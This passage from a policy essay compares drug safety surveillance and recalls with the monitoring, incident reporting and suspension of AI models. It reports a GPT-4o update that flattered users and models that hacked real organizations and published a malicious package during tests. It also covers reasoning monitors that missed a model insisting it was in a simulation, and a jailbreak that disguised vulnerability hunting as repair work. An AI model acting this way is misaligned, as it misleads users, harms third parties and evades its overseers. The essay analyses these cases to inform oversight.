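But usage logs record what the model said, not what happened afterwards. In the rofecoxib studies, the same records contained both the prescriptions and the heart attacks. With AI, the developer has the record of the conversation, but any record of the harm is held by a hospital, a bank or the police. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, the log may end with the user thanking the chatbot, even if the user is in the emergency room the next day. A shop whose customers' card numbers leak through a flaw in its website may never find out that a model wrote the faulty code. The victim of a scam cannot tell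 which model, if any, wrote the messages.

The logs are also incomplete. Some business customers have agreements that bar the developer from keeping their data. Open-weight models run on other people's computers and send no usage data to anyone, so someone planning a serious crime has good reason to prefer them. Developers occasionally announce how many users they have, but they don't publish regular counts by model and type of use, so outsiders who hear about ten incidents can't tell whether ten is a lot.

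Drug regulators also lack totals, so they use the reporting ratio, which could work for complaints about AI too. If 300 of 10,000 complaints about a new version mention dangerous medical advice, and 500 of 100,000 complaints about older versions do, the ratio is 6 (3% divided by 0.5%), and someone should investigate. A regulator would need complaints about different developers' models in one place, sorted into the same categories. The ratio would also miss harms that users enjoy or don't notice.

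A small rise in a common problem would be the hardest harm to detect, as it was with rofecoxib. If long conversations with chatbots slightly raised the risk of a psychiatric crisis, the rise would be easy to miss, because such crises have many causes and most doctors would not think to ask about chatbots. Weidinger and colleagues note that the risks of users' relationships with chatbots may develop in unexpected ways over time, and call for more long-term studies of users.

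The case-crossover method could help researchers detect psychiatric harm. They could ask psychiatric patients for permission to obtain their chat histories, then compare their chatbot use in the month before a crisis with their use in earlier months. The main difficulty would be telling cause from effect, since people who are becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more because they can't sleep. Drug researchers face a similar problem when patients take a medicine for the first symptoms of the illness under study. Patadia and colleagues used a statistical check to screen out such cases.

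A regulator could also copy Sentinel's design by sending the same question to several developers, who would each search their own logs and return only counts. Conversations with chatbots can be as private as medical records, so this would be much easier to defend than a government database of them. The counts would supply the missing totals for models that run on developers' servers, but someone would still have to connect the use with the outcome.

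### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

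That was weak evidence in this case because the trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the update. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well in the trial. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that adding a reward based on these ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

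OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the reversal followed widespread complaints that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

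Five days is far shorter than the five years that rofecoxib was on sale. But the change was easy to see because it affected ordinary conversations and users could post examples online. OpenAI noticed a change in the model's behavior without having to establish that anyone had been hurt, and its account includes no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice. If the update had made the model slightly worse at discouraging people from stopping their medication, users might have had nothing striking to post.

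OpenAI's case uncomfortably resembles the rofecoxib trial of 2000. In both, someone had early evidence of a problem, but the decision-makers had a more comfortable explanation or a number they trusted more. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behavior problems, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment. It also concluded that real use will sometimes reveal problems before its tests do.

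### Searching 481 million transcripts

OpenAI could see the sycophancy in ordinary conversations. Anthropic's search for models that had broken into real systems during tests shows that a few serious incidents can be hard to find in a very large set of records, even for a company that owns all the records.

OpenAI's disclosure of the accidental Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the review had found three incidents and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

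Anthropic had used AI agents to select the transcripts for this first review, and the agents missed the set that contained the fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR.

Anthropic ran its search of 481 million transcripts only after that, and found nothing else as severe. The transcripts included records from the company's security testers, from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, from training, and from agents working under other agents. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on about 2% of the transcripts for Claude to review. This costs less than having Claude review every transcript, but the second stage can't find an incident that the first has discarded.

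Anthropic searched records from its own tests and training, where it had the model's reasoning and actions and knew what the model was supposed to be doing. It doesn't mention searching customers' conversations. Misuse by customers is harder to find because the developer has to guess what the customer intends.

A search months later could not have prevented any damage. The runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and in one of them Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Anthropic therefore also replayed the first three incidents to see whether its monitors would have caught them. The monitors it now runs during tests, which can stop a model in the middle of a task, reliably caught this behavior. The filters that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and a separate filter for autonomous actions would have blocked two.

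Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. The model repeatedly said it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to treat the harm as unreal. A developer that uses AI to search logs faces a problem that drug safety monitoring doesn't, because the model under investigation wrote much of the evidence.

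The incidents led Anthropic to improve its tests by adding a new kind of hacking exercise, with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models always said first, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

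### Duties to report incidents

Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had publicly reported one. If every developer kept its incidents secret, each could learn only from its own. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to report some incidents to the authorities.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is meant to produce evidence for later policies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices but gives government bodies ways to check what the companies say. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of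 practice sets deadlines for the first report.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
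| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The two rules cover different incidents. The EU code applies when a developer has good reason to suspect that its model led, even indirectly, to one of the listed harms, and a single death is enough. SB 53 covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

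Anthropic's four incidents, as the company describes them, don't seem to meet California's definition. Nobody was hurt, the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, and Claude did not try to hide what it had done. The sycophancy episode would not have met the definition either. The public knows about these cases because the companies chose to publish them. Singer and colleagues think California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

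Anthropic's June proposal for a federal law would require developers to report stolen weights even if no one has been hurt. It keeps the 15-day deadline, but the 15 days would start when the developer learns facts that give it a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A deadline that starts at discovery gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. The fourth Claude incident happened in January, but even under a broader law, a 15-day deadline would have started only in August. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical incidents, but it does not specify how thoroughly they must search.

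There are hardly any figures on incidents yet. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it reviews. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers who follow the EU code send their reports to the European Commission's AI Office.

Even when figures appear, nobody will be able to calculate a reporting ratio from them. Drug regulators find signals by collecting enormous numbers of minor and doubtful reports, most of which mean little individually. The AI rules cover a few grave incidents, which would naturally be investigated one by one, like plane crashes. Those investigations are well worth doing, but they won't reveal that a model slightly increases the number of people who lose their savings. To detect that, a regulator would also need to collect minor complaints. SB 53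 requires a channel for public reports, but only for critical safety incidents, which ordinary users will seldom be able to recognize.

### Harms that leave no time to learn

Monitoring limits the damage from a product if someone can detect the harm and stop it before too much accumulates. If a model's bad advice injures 20 people a day, and the developer takes five days to notice and restore an older version, about 100 people will be hurt. If the developer takes five years, the number is over 36,000. When harm accumulates gradually like this, faster detection does almost as much good as a better test before release.

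The calculation assumes that the harm stops when the product is withdrawn. This was roughly true of rofecoxib. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals rose after rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib, came on the market, and that the excess disappeared within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal. It was also true of GPT-4o's flattery, apart from whatever people had already done because of it. But if a model helps someone make a contagious virus, the virus can keep spreading after the model is switched off.

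The usual alert rule also requires at least three reports, which is reasonable for hepatitis but not for an engineered pandemic. Anthropic's proposal singles out biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of these, because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse. It also calls for disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, and warns that these take years to build and can't be put together during a crisis.

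Most cyberattacks do limited damage, and defenders routinely learn from them. But an attack on widely used software can reach thousands of computers within hours, so a report to the government 15 days later will help only with future attacks. For such attacks, the developer needs monitors that can interrupt the model while it is working, which is possible only if the model runs on the developer's servers.

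For the largest harms, developers can still learn from near misses. They can see in their logs how many accounts persistently ask for help with dangerous viruses, how far those accounts get, and which filter stops them. If the number of such accounts doubles in a year, or if they begin to get through the first filter more often, the developer has a warning before anyone is hurt. These records could also narrow some of the very wide ranges in Anthropic's estimates of catastrophic risk, which depend partly on how many people try to cause a catastrophe. But finding no such accounts is poor evidence that nobody is trying, because the most capable groups will split their questions among many accounts, disguise them as ordinary research, or download a model and ask it in private.

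## Restricting and recalling a model

The FDA rarely withdraws a drug that turns out to be more dangerous than its trials suggested. It usually tries milder measures first, so that patients who need the drug can keep taking it. AI developers can take similar measures with models that run on their own servers. In June 2026, a US government order took a frontier model off the market for the first time, on evidence that is still disputed.

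### From a warning to a withdrawal

The mildest measure is a change to the label, such as a new warning or a lower dose. If the drug could kill or seriously injure patients, FDA can require a boxed warning, printed inside a black border at the top of the prescribing information. Since 2007 it has been able to order label changes when a company won't agree to them. But doctors can still prescribe the drug to the patients the warning describes.

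Many doctors kept prescribing the heartburn drug cisapride to patients who should not have taken it, even after a stronger warning. The drug could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. FDA strengthened the boxed warning in June 1998, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about it. Smalley and colleagues (2000) checked patients' records at three sites and found that the share of cisapride users who should not have been taking it fell only from 26% to 24% at one site, from 30% to 28% at another, and from 60% to 58% at the third. The manufacturer ended ordinary sales in 2000.

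Restricted distribution is stronger because a patient can't get the drug unless someone has met the conditions. Thalidomide returned this way in July 1998, when FDA approved it for a painful skin complication of leprosy. The manufacturer could supply it only through registered doctors and pharmacies. A woman who could become pregnant had to test negative for pregnancy before starting, take further tests throughout treatment, and use two forms of contraception. Pharmacists could dispense no more than four weeks' supply at a time. In South America, where doctors had kept using thalidomide against leprosy under looser controls, Castilla and colleagues (1996) identified 34 children born with thalidomide injuries after 1965.

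Congress gave FDA a general power to require such programs in 2007. FDA can insist that doctors have special training, that only hospitals give the drug, or that every patient joins a registry. It is less clear how well the programs work. In 2013, the health department's inspector general reviewed 49 of them and found that FDA had judged that only seven met all their goals.

FDA can order recalls of medical devices, food, biological products such as vaccines and, since 2018, controlled substances such as opioids. For other drugs, it has to ask the company to recall them. If the company refuses, FDA can go to court to seize the stock or stop sales. It can also withdraw its approval, but it must first offer the company a hearing. In October 2020, FDA proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, because a large trial had found no benefit. It did not complete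 the withdrawal until April 2023.

In an emergency, the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval before any hearing. The only well-known use of this power was in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. The FDA seldom needs it, because a company that kept selling a drug after the FDA asked it to stop would face bad publicity and lawsuits from anyone the drug injured afterward.

### The withdrawal and return of natalizumab

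In November 2004, FDA gave accelerated approval to natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug, after patients taking it had about two thirds fewer relapses in a year than patients on a placebo. Its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales on 28 February 2005 because two trial patients who had taken it with another drug for more than two years appeared to have PML, a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. One of them had died. FDA's advisory, published the same day, gave the number of cases, the disease and the combination of drugs.

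Two cases were enough because PML was almost unknown in people with multiple sclerosis, whereas the heart attacks that rofecoxib caused looked like any others. The link was also biologically plausible, because natalizumab keeps immune cells out of the brain and PML comes from a common virus that the immune system normally controls.

After sales stopped, investigators looked for more cases. Yousry and colleagues (2006) reported on 3,116 of the 3,417 people who had recently taken natalizumab in trials. They confirmed three cases, including a patient with Crohn's disease whose doctors had first diagnosed a brain tumor. They estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 over an average of 18 months, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

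FDA's outside advisers discussed the results at a two-day public meeting in March 2006 and voted unanimously to bring the drug back. Sales resumed that summer under strict conditions. Doctors were to prescribe natalizumab on its own, and generally only to patients whom other treatments had failed. Every doctor, pharmacy, infusion center and patient had to enroll in a program with a registry. Before each monthly infusion, a nurse asked about new symptoms, and doctors reported on each patient at set intervals.

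FDA allowed natalizumab back on the market even though it expected more cases of PML. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012) counted 212 cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000, which was twice the earlier estimate but within its confidence interval. With more cases, researchers could also identify who was at risk. Patients without antibodies to the virus had a risk below 0.1 per 1,000. The risk was about 11 per 1,000 for patients who had antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. Doctors could now use a blood test to choose patients. A permanent ban would have prevented those 212 cases, but it would also have denied the drug to tens of thousands of people who could take it fairly safely, and nobody would have learned how to identify them.

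### Restricting a model that stays on its developer's servers

A usage policy, the developer's list of forbidden uses, is the closest thing an AI model has to a warning label. The developer can close the accounts of people who break the rules, but the policy itself mainly influences people who were willing to comply. Some doctors ignored the cisapride warning even though they wanted their patients to get better, and someone planning a cyberattack doesn't have even that reason to obey a usage policy.

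A filter is a stronger restriction because it acts on each request. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities through distillation, they pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Anthropic reported at the launch in June 2026 that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Biologists were affected far more often, because the company had set the filters to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. It later retrained the biology filter to flag far fewer harmless requests, much as a drug's label can become less restrictive once doctors know which patients are at risk.

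Customers can work around a restriction only if they know about it. Fable also came with limits on helping to develop advanced AI models, and Anthropic planned not to tell users when these took effect, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Critics suspected the company of hindering its competitors, and it dropped the plan after a backlash. If a filter is hidden, a researcher can't tell whether an answer is poor because the problem is hard or because a weaker model wrote it.

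Vetted access is the AI counterpart of thalidomide's program. Anthropic did not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities. In April 2026, it gave about 50 organizations access under Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Each new partner had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

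The thalidomide program placed requirements on the doctor, the pharmacist and the patient, under rules that FDA had approved. Anthropic chose its partners itself, although it consulted the government. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that developers are becoming the gatekeepers of strategically important technology while facing strong commercial incentives that may conflict with the public's interests. A company could favor its best customers by labeling them trusted defenders. Publishing the admission criteria and letting rejected applicants appeal to someone other than the company would make such favoritism harder.

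Developers can also widen access in stages and use each stage to collect evidence for the next. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Access to Mythos expanded from 50 organizations to about 200, and the public then gained access to the same class of model through Fable, with filters in place.

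The last of these stages came surprisingly fast. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for general release. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 and described its safeguards as robust enough. The company had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, so the first statement may have been out of date, but Anthropic alone decided when the evidence was sufficient.

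OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra, which it believed could break into well-protected systems on its own. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that while Astra was delayed, the company gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra's public version would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but not with building attacks, and trusted users would eventually get more help. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* adds that ChatGPT users could review an action the safeguards had flagged, but for customers who had built Astra into their own software, the task would stop.

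Unlike thalidomide's program, vetted access to a model is useful for only a limited time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Restricting Mythos therefore mainly gave defenders time, and the benefit depends on how they use it. By June, the model was finding flaws faster than software makers could check and repair them.

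### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave its Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity filters. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden help) without finding one. By the rule of three, equally skilled attackers might still find one about every 330 hours. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test, and Anthropic said that probably nobody could rule out such jailbreaks completely.

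Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials on Thursday evening that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat.

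A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and placed both models under export controls. No foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use them without a license, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. No drug company could recall a product so quickly. But the recall was also broader than the order, since it removed Fable from American users.

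The government's reasons came out mostly through the press. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official instead emphasized that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks.

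A jailbreak doesn't explain the order well, because it would help American criminals as much as foreign ones, and the order left Americans free to use Fable. A flaw in Fable's filters was also no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, since Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity filters to bypass. Concern about foreign intelligence services fits the order better, although Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries.

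#### The disputed finding

Amazon has not published its report, and the public knows about it mainly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read it at Anthropic's invitation. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to look for security problems when asked directly, but helped when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into programs that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this exactly what defenders need from a model.

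Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, described a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The company said that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Its second account, *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, adds that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

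If these tests are right, the finding demonstrated almost no marginal risk, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But the tests do not address the government's more serious concern. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety argues that if people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable might pose the kind of foreseeable national security risk that would lead a government to intervene if another technology posed it. On this view, the fact that Amazon's researchers got past a filter at all mattered more than the flaws they found.

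How worrying this is depends on which requests got past the filter. Anthropic sets its filters to block dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and a wide "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests in that margin, while a universal one gives access to the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic considers Amazon's technique a minor jailbreak.

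A minor jailbreak is weak evidence that a universal one exists. Suppose that skilled researchers would find a minor jailbreak within three days 90% of the time if the filters protect the dangerous abilities well, and 100% of the time if they don't. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the filters are weak by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. These numbers are invented, but minor jailbreaks are so common that the true ratio is unlikely to be large. The officials had to decide on Friday, when the report was one day old, and could not have known whether the jailbreak was minor or universal. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

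#### The new filter and the return

That weekend, more than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed named organizations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

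Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it would also make Fable flag harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging. The company did not say how much more often, so outsiders can't weigh this drawback against the benefit. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to stop the behavior would make the model worse for defenders.

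The new filter's benefit looks small. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The filter may still have been worth adding if it also stops related techniques that draw out more of Fable's abilities, but Anthropic does not report testing this.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5 had at launch, though its filters were still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5.

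### Comparing the two suspensions

| | Natalizumab | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for suspending | One death and a second suspected case of a rare disease | A private report that researchers had bypassed a filter; no known victims |
| Published reasons | An FDA advisory on the same day | None in detail; reporters obtained the letter |
| Authority | The makers suspended sales, in consultation with FDA | An export control order to one company |
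| Time away | 15 months | 19 days |
| Evidence for returning | A published review of 3,116 patients and a public meeting | Private talks and unpublished government tests of the filters |
| Conditions of return | Narrower use, a registry and checks before each infusion | A new filter, promises to report misuse, and the threat of new controls |

The evidence against natalizumab was much stronger than the evidence against Fable, but suspending Fable also did less harm to its users. Patients who lost natalizumab had few good alternatives, and some were likely to suffer permanent damage. Most of Fable's users could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening. A government can reasonably act on weaker evidence when a false alarm does less harm. Suppose that suspending a model costs a total of $30 million a day, or $570 million over 19 days, and that a serious cyberattack would cost $10 billion. The suspension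 is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than 5.7 percentage points. A suspected universal jailbreak might justify a pause of a day or two while experts check it, but a result that Haiku 4.5 could also produce would not justify a 19-day suspension.

The difference in published reasons is harder to excuse. In 2005, any neurologist could read how many patients had fallen ill and what they had taken, and look for the same symptoms in their own patients. Security experts could not check the case against Fable this way. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that this was the job of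 CAISI, the department's AI testing center. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new filters and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers do not seem to have found the old filters seriously deficient.

FDA's powers over drugs are also much better established than the use of export controls on AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Reddie explains that the authority is unsettled because export law is based on something crossing a border, but Fable's weights never left the United States, and foreign users received only its answers. The government used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license. Kessler told Congress that, unlike license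 applications, such letters don't need review by other departments.

The conditions for lifting the controls on Anthropic's models were less specific than those for natalizumab's return, which a nurse could follow. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for future models, and to report malicious activity. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Nobody has said publicly what change of circumstances would be enough. The closest equivalent to natalizumab's registry is a rule that Anthropic itself introduced at the launch. The company keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' data, so that it can investigate attacks.

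The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It opposes an FDA for AI, but points out that the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds under a law that provides for oversight. It calls the White House's informal process "somehow worse than a formal licensing process", because informality makes decisions obscure and almost impossible to dispute. It also warns that companies that decline the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Kessler's testimony gives this warning some support. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow the process in the president's June executive order.

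Cato's comparison makes drug regulation sound more orderly than it often is. FDA did not use its formal procedures against natalizumab either, because the companies agreed to suspend the drug. The suspension was easier to accept mainly because FDA published the evidence and debated the drug's return in public. A government could do both for an AI model without a new licensing law, though it might have to withhold details that would help attackers.

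### What finding should trigger a recall

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The company said that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". That is true if the standard is no jailbreaks at all, which is the absence-of-harm standard applied to filters, because no filter now in use would meet it. Officials apparently had a narrower standard in mind, since one told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. Such a standard would have stopped only models at Mythos's level or above. But OpenAI's Astra was at least close to that level by September, so within a few months the two standards would have differed fairly little in effect.

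A workable rule has to distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and proposes scoring each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack;
- how easily other people could discover or obtain it.

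Amazon's finding would score very low on the first point, if Anthropic's tests are right, and fairly low on the next two. It might score high on the last, because asking a model to repair code is an obvious approach. A regulator could set a score at which a developer must add a filter within days, and a higher one at which it must suspend the model. Developers should not do the scoring alone, since Anthropic had an interest in rating this jailbreak as minor. The first point is the easiest for outsiders to check, because they can give the same task to older models.

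### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

All these measures depend on the developer handling every request, so none works on the copies that people run themselves after a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can remove the file from its website, which may stop casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can pass it on. Unlike recalled pills left in cupboards, these copies don't run out or expire.

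Vetting the people who receive the weights offers little protection, because any one of them can give the file to everyone else. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Glasswing's partners, by contrast, could use Mythos only through servers, where Anthropic could cut off their access.

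Export controls don't solve the problem either. Reddie notes that they have so far not covered open-weight models, partly because nobody can limit a model's spread once it is published. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to match Fable and Mythos within months.

A little algebra shows how much the option of recall is worth. Suppose there is a probability q that a model will turn out to be dangerous. A safe model does an amount of good b each day over a useful life of T days. A dangerous one does net harm h each day until its developer notices and withdraws it, which takes t days. Releasing the model on the developer's servers does more good than harm on average if

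(1 − q)bT > qht, or q/(1 − q) < (b/h)(T/t)

If the developer publishes the weights, the harm continues for all T days, and the condition becomes

q/(1 − q) < b/h

The acceptable odds of danger are therefore smaller by a factor of T/t when the weights are published. If people use the model for a year, and the developer could withdraw a hosted version in five days, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o, the factor is 73. Suppose a dangerous model does 1,000 times as much harm in a day as a safe one does good. The developer could then release the model on its own servers if the chance of danger was below about 7%, but should publish the weights only if the chance was below 0.1%.

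The advantage of recall disappears for harms that continue after someone switches the model off, such as the spread of an engineered virus. A hosted model that could cause such harms needs nearly as much evidence as an open one. The advantage also shrinks if attackers can already download something equally dangerous, because a recall would then achieve little.

Users can remove the filters and refusals from an open-weight model, so its developer has to test an altered version. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. Wallace and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even this version did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI already offered on its servers. The altered version was perhaps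 slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models.

This is the right kind of test, but its result can become outdated while the model is still available. Two years later, better training methods and tools may let someone get more capability from the same weights. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the test and add a filter, but a developer who has published the weights can only warn people. The evidence therefore needs a margin for later improvements, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate its size. One crude method is to require that the altered model fall far enough short of the dangerous ability that a moderate improvement would not reach it.

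Developers could also offer a model on their own servers for several months before publishing its weights. They would learn which dangerous uses people attempt, and could keep the weights private if something went wrong. This would delay the benefits of open weights, such as letting researchers study a model closely and hospitals run it without sending patients' data to anyone. It would also fail to reveal misuse by people who wait for a version that no one monitors.

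Honest users also benefit when a model cannot be recalled. Foreign companies that relied on Fable lost access in one evening because of a letter sent to someone else, and they had no say in when it came back. A company running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept working. The Fable suspension may therefore encourage customers to choose models that no government can recall, including models that their developers tested less thoroughly than Anthropic tested Fable.

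## Who must prove what, and how firmly

The Commerce Department had no AI safety law to apply when it suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, so it used export controls. Congress still has not passed one. Several rules and drafts now address the evidence a developer should produce, but they disagree on what the evidence must show, who must supply it, how strong it must be, and who decides whether it is good enough.

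Three bills in Congress go furthest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, first published in July. None has become law, and unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

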